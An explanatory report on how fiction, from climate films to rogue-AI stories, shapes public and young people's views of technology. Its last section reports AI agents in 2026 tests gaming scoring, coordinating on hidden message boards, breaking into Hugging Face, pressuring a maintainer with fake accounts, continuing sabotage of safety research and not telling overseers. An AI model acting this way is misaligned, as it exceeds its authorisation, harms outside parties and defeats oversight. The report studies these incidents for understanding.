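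Publicity for *The Day After Tomorrow* had its own effect, as it had for *The Day After*. Leiserowitz and Philip Solomon Hart found that traffic to six websites about global warming was higher than usual from 10 days before the film's release to 19 days after it. Some organisations waited until the film came out to launch their websites and missed the first week of extra visitors. Parents and teachers who want to discuss an AI film with young people may likewise find them most curious while the trailers are still circulating.

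### Do the effects last?

The best test of climate fiction, *Environmental Literature as Persuasion* (Schneider-Mayerson, Gustafson and colleagues, 2020), randomly assigned people to read one of two very different stories about climate change or, as a control, an unrelated story by David Foster Wallace. One of the climate stories, "The Tamarisk Hunter", was a dystopia.

In Literary Hub's *Does Climate Fiction Make a Difference?*, Schneider-Mayerson reports that readers of two climate stories became more concerned that climate change would harm them and future generations. They also gave it a higher priority and expected it to cause more droughts, poverty and refugees. The two stories had similar effects, all small to medium. When the researchers tested the same people a month later, the effects were no longer statistically significant.

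The effects had shrunk by then, but they may not have disappeared. Schneider-Mayerson also warns against assuming that all climate fiction has only a temporary influence. A novel that takes a week to read could affect people differently from a short story, and so could a second story read before the effect of the first has faded.

People who choose to read climate fiction often report a strong reaction. Colby News' *Does Climate Fiction (and Filmmaking) Work?* describes an earlier study in which Schneider-Mayerson asked 161 readers about 19 works. Many said the books had made the crisis feel more urgent, and some had imagined the characters as their own descendants. But many of their emotions were intensely negative, which could discourage people from acting. The study had no comparison group, so it could not show how much of the readers' concern came from the books.

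Howell studied people who went to see *The Age of Stupid* (2009), a climate film narrated by a lone survivor in 2055. The film increased their concern, their motivation to act and their sense that they could make a difference, but these effects had gone 10 to 14 weeks later. Some viewers changed their behaviour, although tenants, for example, could do little to make their homes more energy-efficient. These viewers were already unusually concerned about climate change, knew how to reduce their emissions and had contact with campaign groups, so a less committed audience might have done even less.

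*Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a University of Connecticut dissertation, found that people who felt they had more control over political events were more likely to watch the nuclear war film *The Day After*. It found no effect from watching the film.

Fiction may reach some people who would avoid a documentary. In *Approaching Climate Change Through Fiction?* (2025), people who tended to avoid threatening information had no preference between fiction and non-fiction about climate change, while the others preferred non-fiction.

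Fiske's review suggests why fear of a danger so rarely leads to action. Antinuclear activists held only slightly stronger opinions than other Americans. They differed mainly in that they often thought about nuclear war and believed that people like them could help prevent it. A film can easily keep viewers thinking about a danger for a few weeks, but most disaster films do little to convince them that they could help prevent it, because the ordinary people in these films can only run or hide. The effects of fear alone are also unpredictable. In an experiment for the Connecticut dissertation, frightening messages about nuclear weapons increased activism among women and reduced it among men.

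### Gene editing, cloning and *Jurassic Park*

Research on biotechnology has mostly compared people who follow science fiction with people who do not, so it cannot show whether fiction caused their opinions. In a national survey of Americans in autumn 2003, those who watched more science fiction were more supportive of therapeutic cloning, which aims to produce cells for treating disease.

The results for gene editing are more mixed. In a survey of 1,600 US adults in December 2016 and January 2017, people who paid more attention to science fiction films and series thought both the benefits of editing human genes (such as curing diseases) and the risks (such as worsening inequality) were more likely. They were no more or less concerned overall that gene editing "messes with nature" or has too many unknowns to be safe. Liberals who paid a lot of attention to science fiction were warier than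 other liberals, while conservatives who did so were less wary than other conservatives, so the political gap was smaller among people who followed the genre closely. In a later survey, watching science fiction was not significantly related to support for gene editing.

Science fiction fans may see more risks because the films show so many. An analysis of more than 200 films found that 60% depicted science as dangerous and 35% showed it going out of control. News coverage was more positive. Among articles about gene editing from 2012 to 2017, 96% mentioned benefits and 61% mentioned concerns. People who follow only the news may hear less about what could go wrong, although the disasters in films are not necessarily the likely ones.

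In Hughes and Kitzinger's research, reported in *Science fiction fears?*, most people could tell science from science fiction and used the stories to help them think about the science. Scientists have often worried that fiction makes sensible debate about new technology harder, and the paper describes accusations that stories damage public discussion of genetically modified crops, cloning and nanotechnology.

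Valdez (2014), in *Rejecting Revival*, analysed media coverage of plans to revive extinct species and found that 44% of it mentioned *Jurassic Park*, while 3% mentioned *Frankenstein*. The coverage was still fairly balanced, as 58% presented revival as potentially good and 56% as potentially bad. In a 2022 YouGov poll of Americans, 45% opposed reviving extinct species, but half wanted giant tortoises back in their original habitat if it were possible. Neither study compared people who had seen *Jurassic Park* with people who had not, so the film's influence on these opinions is unknown.

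### How a warning can make a technology attractive

*Jurassic Park* is a warning against reviving dinosaurs, but it also makes living dinosaurs look magnificent. Many viewers must have left the cinema wishing they could visit a safer version of the park.

David Kirby (2010), who studies science in film, uses the term "diegetic prototypes" in *The Future Is Now* for technologies that exist only within a story. They show a large audience that a technology is useful, benevolent and feasible before anyone has built it. In an interview with the Walker Art Center, Kirby explains that characters use these inventions as real objects in their daily lives, which shows audiences how they might fit into society. Some scientists advise filmmakers because they hope audiences will want the technology to become real.

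Kirby contrasts these films with warnings such as *The Day After Tomorrow*, which show a bleak future that people could still avoid. But one film can do both, as *Minority Report* (2002) does. Its police arrest people for murders they have not yet committed, and it also features screens controlled by gestures and advertisements that recognise passers-by. Companies later developed gesture controls, targeted advertising and software for predicting crime. They might have done so without the film, but it had shown millions of people how such inventions could look and work.

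Rogue-AI films also show the technology's appeal. For much of *2001*, HAL is a calm, capable assistant that understands ordinary speech, and a viewer could want such a computer without wanting it to control the airlocks. This may help explain why a fifth of respondents in the survey by Nader and colleagues thought the film portrayed AI positively. *The Day After* had no such appeal, because its viewers would not have wanted nuclear missiles for themselves.

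### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Most Americans who watched *The Day After* had never experienced anything like a nuclear attack. According to Fiske, they imagined one mostly in abstract terms, as total destruction, so the film could supply details they lacked. Many young people today, by contrast, can compare AI films with chatbots they have used.

Everyday experience with chatbots could make a film about AI more or less persuasive. A 14-year-old whose chatbot gets simple homework questions wrong may find Skynet ridiculous, but may take a film about a manipulative chatbot more seriously after using an AI companion. Everyday use can also be falsely reassuring, because a chatbot's polite answers reveal little about how a more powerful system would behave with access to weapons or a company's computers.

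Biotechnology is a closer comparison to AI than nuclear war is, because people benefit from both technologies. If AI fiction affects its fans the way science fiction about gene editing seems to, they could both expect more from AI and fear it more. Combining these opinions into a single score for or against AI would make fiction appear to have no effect.

AI also changes faster than filmmakers can work. Nuclear weapons changed little between the writing of *The Day After* and its broadcast. Filming of *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* began in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the film reached cinemas in May 2025. By then, many of its younger viewers had been talking to chatbots for two years. An AI that seemed far-fetched in the script may look familiar or old-fashioned by the premiere.

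The same speed makes it harder to measure how long a film's influence lasts. If viewers are more worried about AI a month after seeing a film, the cause could be a new model or a widely reported accident. Surveys before and after a film's release, like those for *The Day After Tomorrow*, cannot easily separate the film's effect from the effects of such events. A randomised experiment can, because news about AI would reach both the people who saw the film and those who did not.

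## How do young adults use science fiction when they think about the future of AI?

Young adults often bring up films when they talk about AI, mostly as examples of what could go wrong rather than as predictions. In interviews in Budapest, students could describe a machine takeover in detail, although most thought it was a century or more away. They found it much harder to describe a good future with AI.

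### Imagining a future without expecting it

Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 undergraduates aged 19 to 23 for *Envisioning AI futures*. They interviewed 30 between October 2021 and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the other 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. None was taking a STEM degree or working in IT, and only 15 said they liked science fiction.

The interviewers asked students to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and separately asked what they expected to happen. Most surveys include only the second kind of question, so a student who can picture a robot war but thinks it will never happen would appear unaffected by the films.

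Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without prompting, though most could name only one or two titles. Some had never seen the films they mentioned. One man said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." A woman who did not watch science fiction knew about takeovers from other people and from internet jokes. A survey that counts how many films people have watched would miss this kind of exposure.

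Eight students said that science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of them mentioned it unprompted. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may draw on fiction even when they think they are immune to it. *Socio-technical context for insertable devices*, a paper on technology that people put inside their bodies, describes how this could happen. People remember ideas from films alongside ideas from the news or research, and the more often they see an idea, the more easily it comes to mind.

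However, 43 of the other 52 students (83%) also mentioned science fiction unprompted, so those who denied its influence were just as likely to bring it up. Mentioning a film is a poor sign of influence, since people can call an ambitious colleague Lady Macbeth without having learned about ambition from Shakespeare. About a third of the students used films as shorthand in this way. One answered the question about a bad future with only "Like the Matrix!"

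The questions may also have encouraged students to think of films. They were about robots as well as AI, and about life 50 to 100 years from now, which most people know little about except from fiction.

### Detailed disasters and vague hopes

One student imagined a civil war between humans and robots, with everything in flames, followed by a robot dictatorship and small surviving communities. He thought the scene probably came from a film, but didn't know which one. Other students described people becoming useless, like the passengers in *WALL-E*, or growing apart.

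The students described good futures in much less detail than bad ones. One hoped for better healthcare and education and more security in every country. The most common theme was ease, with robots washing the dishes and people controlling their homes by voice. Only a few students mentioned hopeful science fiction, and their examples were *Star Wars*, *Her* and *Elysium* (2013). In *Elysium*, the rich enjoy miraculous medical machines on a space station while everyone else lives on a ruined Earth. Some students drew on the pleasant scenes that come before a story's trouble starts.

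More than half of the students said the bad future was easier to imagine, and a smaller number said the good one was. Some who chose the good future may have been expressing a wish. One said it was easier to imagine because he wanted it to happen.

Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap". The bad futures involved whole new social orders, while the good ones mostly resembled the present with better appliances. Vicsek and Pinter argue that students could describe bad futures more fully because popular culture, especially science fiction, had given them plots and characters.

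Several students thought films were negative because a story needs conflict. Greely (2023), in *Science fiction and ELSI*, makes the same point about fiction on genetics and the biosciences. Writers have to hold an audience's attention, so they show new technology causing catastrophes much more often than doing good.

Students may also remember the frightening films best. One said that four out of five robot films were about robots taking control, but in Hammele's count of 71 films, AI endangered society in only about one in five. Friendly robots may also be less useful for thinking about the future of AI. *The Terminator* shows what machines do to society as a whole, while Baymax, the nurse in *Big Hero 6*, shows what a kind machine might be like but not how a country full of them would divide work and money.

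The interviews cannot show that films caused the gap. People may find disasters easier to describe than happiness, whatever they have watched. Researchers could check this by asking the same students about a technology that has inspired few well-known disaster films. If the students described good futures with that technology just as vaguely, science fiction about AI would be a less likely explanation for the gap.

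### Exaggerated, partly true and a century away

Only six of the 60 students called science fiction entirely unrealistic, and two called it highly realistic. Students usually said that films exaggerate a real problem, such as dependence on machines or loss of control. One woman said she first thought of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner*, but on reflection she did not expect the future to be like that.

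Students typically thought that the worst futures, if they came at all, were 100 to 200 years away. They thought moderately good futures, with robots helping around the house, were more achievable. A survey that asked only whether an AI takeover was possible would not distinguish these students from people who fear one within their lifetime.

Someone could expect rapid progress in AI and still think a robot uprising was two centuries away. Nader and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which Americans gave a 54% chance that, within ten years, machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than a typical person.

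Vicsek and Pinter worry that this distance makes people less motivated to act, because psychological research suggests that remote threats have this effect. Making a threat feel closer may not be enough to motivate them. Ashkinaze and colleagues used personalised stories to make risks feel closer to US adults, but they note that earlier attempts to do this had inconsistent effects on attitudes and behaviour.

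A few students found the films' portrayal of AI so negative that they became more positive about AI, which Vicsek and Pinter call a "boomerang effect". Vicsek and Pinter also suggest that people may dismiss real concerns because those concerns resemble film plots. The students were recalling past changes of mind, which nobody had measured at the time. But if such reactions are common, they could help explain why surveys find so little average effect, since some viewers would become more afraid and others less. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a review of English-language research published up to 2025, also concludes that the genre's effects are complex and depend heavily on context.

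### What changed after ChatGPT

In the first set of interviews, many students had never used an advanced AI system. Several had only used assistants such as Siri, which they did not consider real AI, so science fiction was often their main source of ideas about AI. By the second set, many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney. They relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and whether AI decisions are fair.

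Opinions about creativity changed too. In 2021 and 2022, students often assumed that machines would not make real art for the foreseeable future, if ever. Few still thought so in the later interviews, and some worried that AI was already taking over artistic work.

Students who had used AI reached different conclusions about the films. Some thought the tools showed how exaggerated the films were, while others wondered what might come next if ChatGPT could already hold a conversation. Experience with AI also did little to close the imagination gap. Students drew on it to describe good futures, but these still looked much like the present, and the man who imagined everything in flames was interviewed as recently as 2025.

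The two sets of interviews involved different students, and Vicsek and Pinter do not give counts for each set. Some of the change could come from differences between the students or from three years of news about AI. ChatGPT may have partly replaced films as a reference point, but the study cannot show by how much.

### Do audiences already read fiction critically?

Jenny Kitzinger, a media researcher at Cardiff University, has long argued that people are better at interpreting science fiction than scientists and officials assume. The title of her 2010 article calls science fiction an "alibi", because it lets experts explain away public concerns about new technology. According to Vicsek and Pinter's summary, most people in her research did not treat films as a simple guide to what was likely to happen.

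Hughes and Kitzinger had reported some of the evidence two years earlier. They held 20 focus groups in England and Wales with 133 people of varied ages and backgrounds, who discussed genetically modified (GM) crops, stem cells and cloning, and nanotechnology. Participants named more than 40 books and films.

Participants worried least about nanotechnology, the technology they associated most with science fiction, and most about GM crops, although they could hardly name any fiction about them. One man eventually suggested *Jack and the Beanstalk*. Their objections to GM crops concerned food, the environment and the power of large companies. One woman used the word "Frankenfoods" to mock opponents of GM crops, saying it made her imagine monster carrots chasing people down the street.

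Only one of the 20 groups clearly confused fact with fiction. Its members had never heard of stem cell research and guessed it involved plant stems. They took their idea of cloning from films and believed a clone would be the same age as the original and think the same thoughts.

Participants often took the hopeful parts of fiction more seriously than the frightening parts. Several pointed out that *Star Trek* had featured something like mobile phones long before they existed. Some teenagers liked the self-parking cars in *I, Robot*, and one thought the film's vision of the future was plausible, even though its robots turn on people. Students in Budapest did almost the reverse, using films mainly to describe bad futures. The difference may come from the questions, since it is easier to pick an appealing gadget from a film than to describe a whole society that has gone right.

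People may also exaggerate how critically they watch films. Hughes and Kitzinger note that most participants presented themselves as intelligent viewers who knew fact from fiction, but accepted that films influenced others, such as children. The researchers therefore also looked at how participants used fiction in conversation.

Vicsek and Pinter accept that people can judge fiction critically, but argue that this does not solve the problem they found, because a student may reject the plot of *The Terminator* and still have no detailed alternative picture of AI's future. Their interviews support both points. They also claim that a lack of alternatives weakens public debate, but they did not test this.

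Focus groups at the University of Texas at Austin give Kitzinger's view some support. Nader and colleagues showed film students, computer science students and university staff clips from *Terminator 2* with a description of Skynet. They then showed clips from other films and games, including *2001* and *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, and pictures of friendlier robots such as R2-D2. Even after watching the clips, participants talked more about bias, privacy and surveillance than about doomsday, which only one of them considered realistic. Another thought that AI would not cause a doomsday by itself but that someone might use it to cause one.

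These participants probably knew more than most people about how films or AI systems work, and some may not have wanted to admit in front of colleagues that *Terminator 2* worried them. Nader and colleagues do not report the number or ages of participants. They asked for participants' views of AI before showing the clips but do not compare those answers with what participants said afterwards.

Sceptical viewers can also be wrong. Nobody in the Texas groups thought a person could form an emotional connection with an AI like the one in *Her*, and a Budapest student in 2021 could not imagine feeling one herself. Four years later, the UK Safer Internet Centre found that many UK children and adolescents thought of a chatbot as a friend.

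### Adolescents who had seen dozens of AI films

Only one of these studies focused on adolescents. In *Perceptions of Selected Makati Science High School Students on Artificial Intelligence*, Brandes, Laud and colleagues (2019) interviewed 30 pupils in grades 9 to 11, roughly ages 14 to 17, at a selective public school in the Philippines. They selected the pupils for their interest in films about AI from 131 who had answered an online survey. The ten who had seen the fewest such films averaged 17, the middle ten 36, and the top ten 49.

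The films most of the pupils had seen were *WALL-E* and *Big Hero 6*, both of which have lovable robot heroes. Yet when the interviewers asked about the dangers of AI, most pupils mentioned the destruction of humanity. They seem to have known stories about both friendly and dangerous AI and used whichever kind suited the question, much like the students in Budapest. Of the pupils whose feelings the films had affected, most described positive feelings, such as amazement, curiosity or attachment to the characters.

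Brandes and colleagues report that about 80% of the pupils agreed that AI like that in the films might become real. They also write that most were unsure, so the 80% probably includes many who answered "maybe". The question covered film AI in general, including helpful robots, so the answers do not show how many pupils expected an AI takeover.

The researchers conclude that the results support cultivation theory, because pupils who had seen the most films reported the strongest effects on their feelings, education, career plans and daily lives. But a pupil might have watched 49 films about robots because they already wanted to build them. Even the group with the lowest exposure had seen many films.

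The pupils who relied only on films had more misconceptions about AI than those who also used the internet and other newer media. Many pupils found some of the science in films convincing and looked up whether it was true. This may be less common elsewhere, since these pupils attended a science school and were interested in the subject.

All these studies are limited by the lack of a comparison group of people who had never come across stories about dangerous AI. Such people would be hard to find, since even students who had not seen *The Terminator* knew its plot. The studies of AI also relied on small groups of well-educated people. A 16-year-old who has left school, or a 9-year-old who has just watched *The Mitchells vs. the Machines*, might use these stories quite differently.

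### Would more hopeful or more realistic stories help?

Many researchers want new stories about AI, but they disagree about what kind. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) asked leading scholars which stories were missing. The scholars wanted more about what AI can really do and how it affects everyday life, because most existing stories present it as either a threat or an easy solution. Vicsek and Pinter want more ambitious stories about better societies, as did a few of the students they interviewed.

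One method they recommend is backcasting, in which a group agrees on a future it wants and works backwards to find the steps that could lead there. This would make people fill in the details that the students left out. They also warn that companies or wealthy countries could present a future that suits them as good for everybody.

Some organisations have already commissioned new stories. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, has run contests for stories set in a plausible and positive 2045. Emilia Javorsky of the institute recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that when the institute began to talk about AI risk, every article about its work had a Terminator in it. *Stories for the Future 2024* (Levent, 2025) describes a workshop at Stanford University where 11 film-makers and AI researchers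 turned research papers into scenes. Every scene had to include AI, but could not present it as a threat or be about whether it was a person. These rules excluded the main sources of conflict in most AI films.

Nobody seems to have tested whether such stories help young people imagine a good future with AI. The closest experiment is probably by Appel and colleagues, in which students who watched *Robot & Frank* came away with a clearer idea of care robots, though a care robot is a much smaller thing to imagine than a good society.

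Research on climate change suggests that hopeful stories could make the futures they describe seem less likely. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested personalised letters written as if by a person or child in the future. Compared with a control group, people who read the letters felt more positive about a future in which society had acted on climate change, but thought that future less likely. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. If hopeful stories about AI had the same effect, they might help people picture a good future but also make it seem like wishful thinking.

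Stories about wise and caring AI could make people trust AI too much. ASU News' *Friend or foe?* describes an experiment in which a simple statement about an AI system could lead users to find it more trustworthy and empathetic. Many young people already tell chatbots secrets or assume that chatbots' answers are true, so such a story might do them more harm than a dystopian film like *The Terminator*.

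In *Understanding Adolescents' Perceptions of Benefits and Risks in Health AI Technologies* (2025), interviewers used short, more realistic fictional scenarios about health AI to get adolescents talking about their hopes and concerns. They did not test whether the scenarios improved anyone's understanding.

In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose better tests, which would randomly assign people to experience different versions of a simulated future and measure how they respond. They suspect that few scientists do this because it is hard to know whether the results would apply to the real future.

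A simpler experiment could test the imagination gap directly. Researchers could have each adolescent read a hopeful AI story, a realistic one, a rogue-AI story or something unrelated. A few weeks later, they could ask everyone to describe a good and a bad future with AI and say how likely each one was. If the hopeful story worked, its readers would describe the good future in more detail than the other groups and rate it at least as likely.

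## Which parts of the rogue-AI story match how real AI systems fail?

In 2026, AI systems worked together without permission, broke into another company's computers and tried to pressure a stranger into helping them, all of which had previously happened only in films. But investigators found no sign that these systems hated people, and many of the systems were trying to pass a test. Other harms can happen without a rogue AI, when a person misuses a system or trusts it too much.

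### A cleaning robot that earns 50 points instead of 10

Developers often train an AI system by scoring its behaviour, with a score called a reward, and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Suppose a company trains a cleaning robot this way and gives it one point for each unit of dirt it collects. In a room with 10 units of dirt, a robot that cleans once earns 10 points. A robot that cleans the room, then tips the dirt out and collects it again four times, earns 50 points. The training will favour tipping the dirt out, even though it leaves the floor no cleaner.

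This is reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on a measure without doing what its designers wanted the measure to capture. The company wanted a clean room but rewarded the robot for collecting dirt. The robot is neither broken nor hostile to its owner. If the company instead gave 10 points for a clean floor, tipping would gain the robot nothing. But if the score depended on a camera image of the floor, the robot might do just as well by pushing the dirt under a rug.

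Reward hacking is one of several failure modes, or specific ways an AI system or its use goes wrong. The same robot can illustrate the others, some of which mainly concern agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little human direction.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The system scores well without doing the job | The robot tips dirt out and collects it again |
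| Goals that generalise wrongly | The system learns a goal that worked in training but not elsewhere | After training in homes where every small object on the floor was rubbish, the robot throws away an earring |
| Deception | The system gives people, or their automatic checks, a false picture | The robot reports that it has cleaned a room it never entered |
| Exceeding instructions | An agent does things that nobody authorised | The robot goes next door to find more dirt |
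| Misuse | A person uses the system to do harm | The owner spies on a lodger through the robot's camera |
| Biased or false output | The system gives wrong answers, or works worse for some people than others | The robot misunderstands people with certain accents |
| Over-reliance | People trust or depend on the system too much | The family stops looking under the sink and misses a leak |

Reward hacking and wrongly generalised goals are easy to confuse. Reward hacking, as when the robot tips out dirt, comes from faulty scoring. When the robot throws away the earring, the scoring may have been fine, but the homes it trained in were too similar for anyone to notice that it had learned the wrong goal.

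### What happened in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the way the instructions require. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but some found a way to leave each other messages.

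The most detailed independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These agents reached private databases at Hugging Face, and most were looking for information about how the test was scored.

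The attack was also unnecessary. The agents had already worked out the answers by improper means, but their written reasoning shows they expected a checker to read the record of their actions and disqualify them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the answers they had.

In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot". However, the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and used AI to read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from their report.

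The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, had its own incident later that month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test. In the worst case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). The attempt caused no real-world harm.

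Anthropic found four incidents in cybersecurity tests of its Claude models. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online. Anthropic then used AI to review 9.2 million transcripts from its records and found nothing else as serious.

All these agents were taking hacking tests with some of their usual safeguards switched off. People had asked them to break into systems, but not the ones they chose. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary chatbot would do anything similar.

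### Did the agents mean harm?

Skynet sets out to destroy humanity, and PAL, the phone assistant in *The Mitchells vs. the Machines*, wants revenge on its inventor. METR found nothing like either motive in the attack on Hugging Face. It used AI to sort the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the attack's busiest period. Of the 100 agents, 97 were looking for information about the scoring or access to it, 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents or the group. Hurting Hugging Face was not among the reasons. METR did not have time to check the sorting carefully, but the results fit the messages that its team read.

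Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another asked the group about emailing a real researcher for access to data, and a third vetoed the email because it would be manipulative. These concerns rarely stopped the agents for long. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

VIKI, the central computer in *I, Robot*, resembles real AI failures more closely than Skynet does, because it harms people while pursuing a goal that its makers gave it. Anthropic reports a milder, related problem in Mythos 5, which sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve what a user wants. Measurements of the model's internal activity suggest that it represents these actions as violations while carrying them out.

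Researchers also test whether a model will work against the people it is supposed to help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which a model acts as a research assistant at an AI company and has the chance to sabotage safety research. In other tests, AISI gave models work in which sabotage was already under way. Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7.

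Rates like these are far from a rebellion, but even 3% could matter in a system that handles thousands of tasks a day. The rates also don't show why a model continued, and it may just have been finishing whatever it found half-done.

The lack of malice is only partly reassuring, because a company whose data is stolen has the same problem whatever the thief's motive. METR also did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

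### Was there a moment of awakening?

The July attack had no turning point like the moment Skynet becomes self-aware in the *Terminator* films. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. On 4 July their activity caused an outage, and OpenAI paused some tests while it investigated. It restarted them on 7 July, and the main attack on Hugging Face came four days later.

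Once the attack was under way, though, the share of agents on the message board that took part rose from about 20% to more than 90% on 11 July.

Experiments published in November show how AI systems can change this quickly without becoming conscious. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that included one faulty test. Agents could pass that test only with a trick that the instructions forbade. They could follow the rules by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault.

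Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, where agents could look at each other's earlier work, 94% cheated if they saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% if they saw only honest work. The model, its goal and its rules stayed the same while the example it was shown changed.

Even when an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw a cheat still cheated. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

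The cheating did not carry over when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Warnings from honest agents also worked well if the cheat had not already been accepted. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but that number fell to 12 after one warning and to 2 after a second warning. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

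Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems, so the percentages may not apply to other kinds of work. But they give a better picture of sudden change than Skynet does. A system that behaves well in one setting can behave badly in another, and developers who test it only in isolation may miss the bad behavior.

Another familiar scene, in which the AI copies itself across the world's computers, had no real counterpart at the start of 2026. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) summarises a December 2025 AISI report that found no evidence of models trying to copy themselves without prompting. In July, an agent running low on its computing allowance took the smaller step of passing its notes to a newer agent with the same task.

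### Consciousness and a robot body

Some of the agents' reasoning reads like film dialogue. On discovering the others, one wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". This is weak evidence of excitement, because language models learn to write from human text, and people write like this when they are excited. Similarly, words such as "wanted" and "expected" conveniently describe what an agent wrote and did, but using them does not establish that it felt anything.

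Researchers can measure some of what happens inside a model. Vaid built a detector for signs that a small model was treating cheating as permitted. The scale ran from 0, for an agent working alone, to 1, for an agent told that cheating was allowed. Agents scored 0.49 after seeing an accepted cheat and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without a label. This helps explain what the model did, but a system could register permission without experiencing anything.

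Whether any AI system is conscious remains an open question. The incidents do not settle it, because a cleaning robot can tip out dirt for points, and an agent can attack a company, without being conscious.

The agents in these incidents didn't need bodies either. None had one, and they acted through code, messages and online accounts, whereas many children picture AI as a robot. The Entity, the bodiless program in the recent *Mission: Impossible* films, is more realistic in this respect than a Terminator. Robots can fail too, but a child who watches only for robots would miss incidents like these.

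### One villain or a crowd?

Films usually portray dangerous AI as a single character with a name and a voice, whereas the agents in July gave themselves hundreds of names. Some assigned work to others, and the busiest coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Others argued, duplicated each other's work or apologised for false alarms. Several gave up their own chance of passing the test so that the rest could learn from what happened.

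About 95% of the agents were copies of the same internal research model, so in one sense the crowd was a single character. Most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. This similarity may have made cooperation easier by helping the agents understand each other's messages. METR noticed that they often did so even when a message seemed to leave out essential context.

In *I, Robot*, the household robots attack because VIKI commands them to. Vaid's agents didn't need a commander because they could copy a neighbour. Removing a ringleader may therefore help less than it does in films, where the whole army tends to collapse when the central computer is destroyed.

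A story with a single villain also draws attention away from the people involved. *The Terminator*, for example, spends little time on the officials who connected Skynet to the weapons. In the real cases, OpenAI ran a test with many impossible tasks on systems that could reach one another, AISI gave its agents access to the open internet, and Anthropic's tests were connected to the internet by mistake. None of the people involved intended an attack, but their decisions made one possible.

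### A hero with an off switch

Ivan, the 15-year-old from Serbia who thought people could stop a bad AI with "one button", was partly right, because people did stop these agents. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, and Hugging Face shut out the agents that were still attacking it on 13 July.

The hard part was noticing the activity in time. AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison, dates it to 25 to 28 July, so some of it went on for days before anyone noticed. Delays can also come after discovery. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI incident report about an agent that contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the agent kept running for another two and a half hours.

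It is also not always clear who shut an AI system down. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators that METR had identified. METR thinks something outside the agents shut them down, but does not know what. But OpenAI reports that agents compromised more of its systems after 13 July.

Film AIs usually fight to stay on. In July, some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, and one message included a request that a volunteer accept "permadeath". This counts against the idea that every capable AI will try to preserve itself. But the agents made these sacrifices to help the group cheat, so their behavior does not show that such systems are safe to switch off. A system could also resist being switched off without fearing death, because it cannot finish its task once it is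 off.

None of the agents told a human, though METR found that between three and six considered it. One reasoned that reporting was not its task.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how several teams responded by spending weeks on tighter internet controls and live monitoring. This was not much like Sarah Connor's fight against the machines in the *Terminator* films. AISI paused its riskiest tests during the work and resumed most of its testing around the start of October.

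### HAL 9000 comes closer

HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, resembles real AI more than most film villains do. It has no humanoid body, talks politely, does useful work and controls the equipment that keeps the crew alive. It also reports a fault that the astronauts cannot find, and when a computer on Earth disagrees, HAL blames human error, much as chatbots sometimes defend a wrong answer.

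The cause of HAL's breakdown is also fairly realistic. The sequel, *2010* (1984), explains that officials ordered HAL to hide the mission's purpose from the crew, which conflicted with its basic job of giving accurate information. Nobody wanted HAL to kill, but it had been given instructions it could not fully obey. OpenAI's agents were in a similar position when they had to break into a program by a method that could not work.

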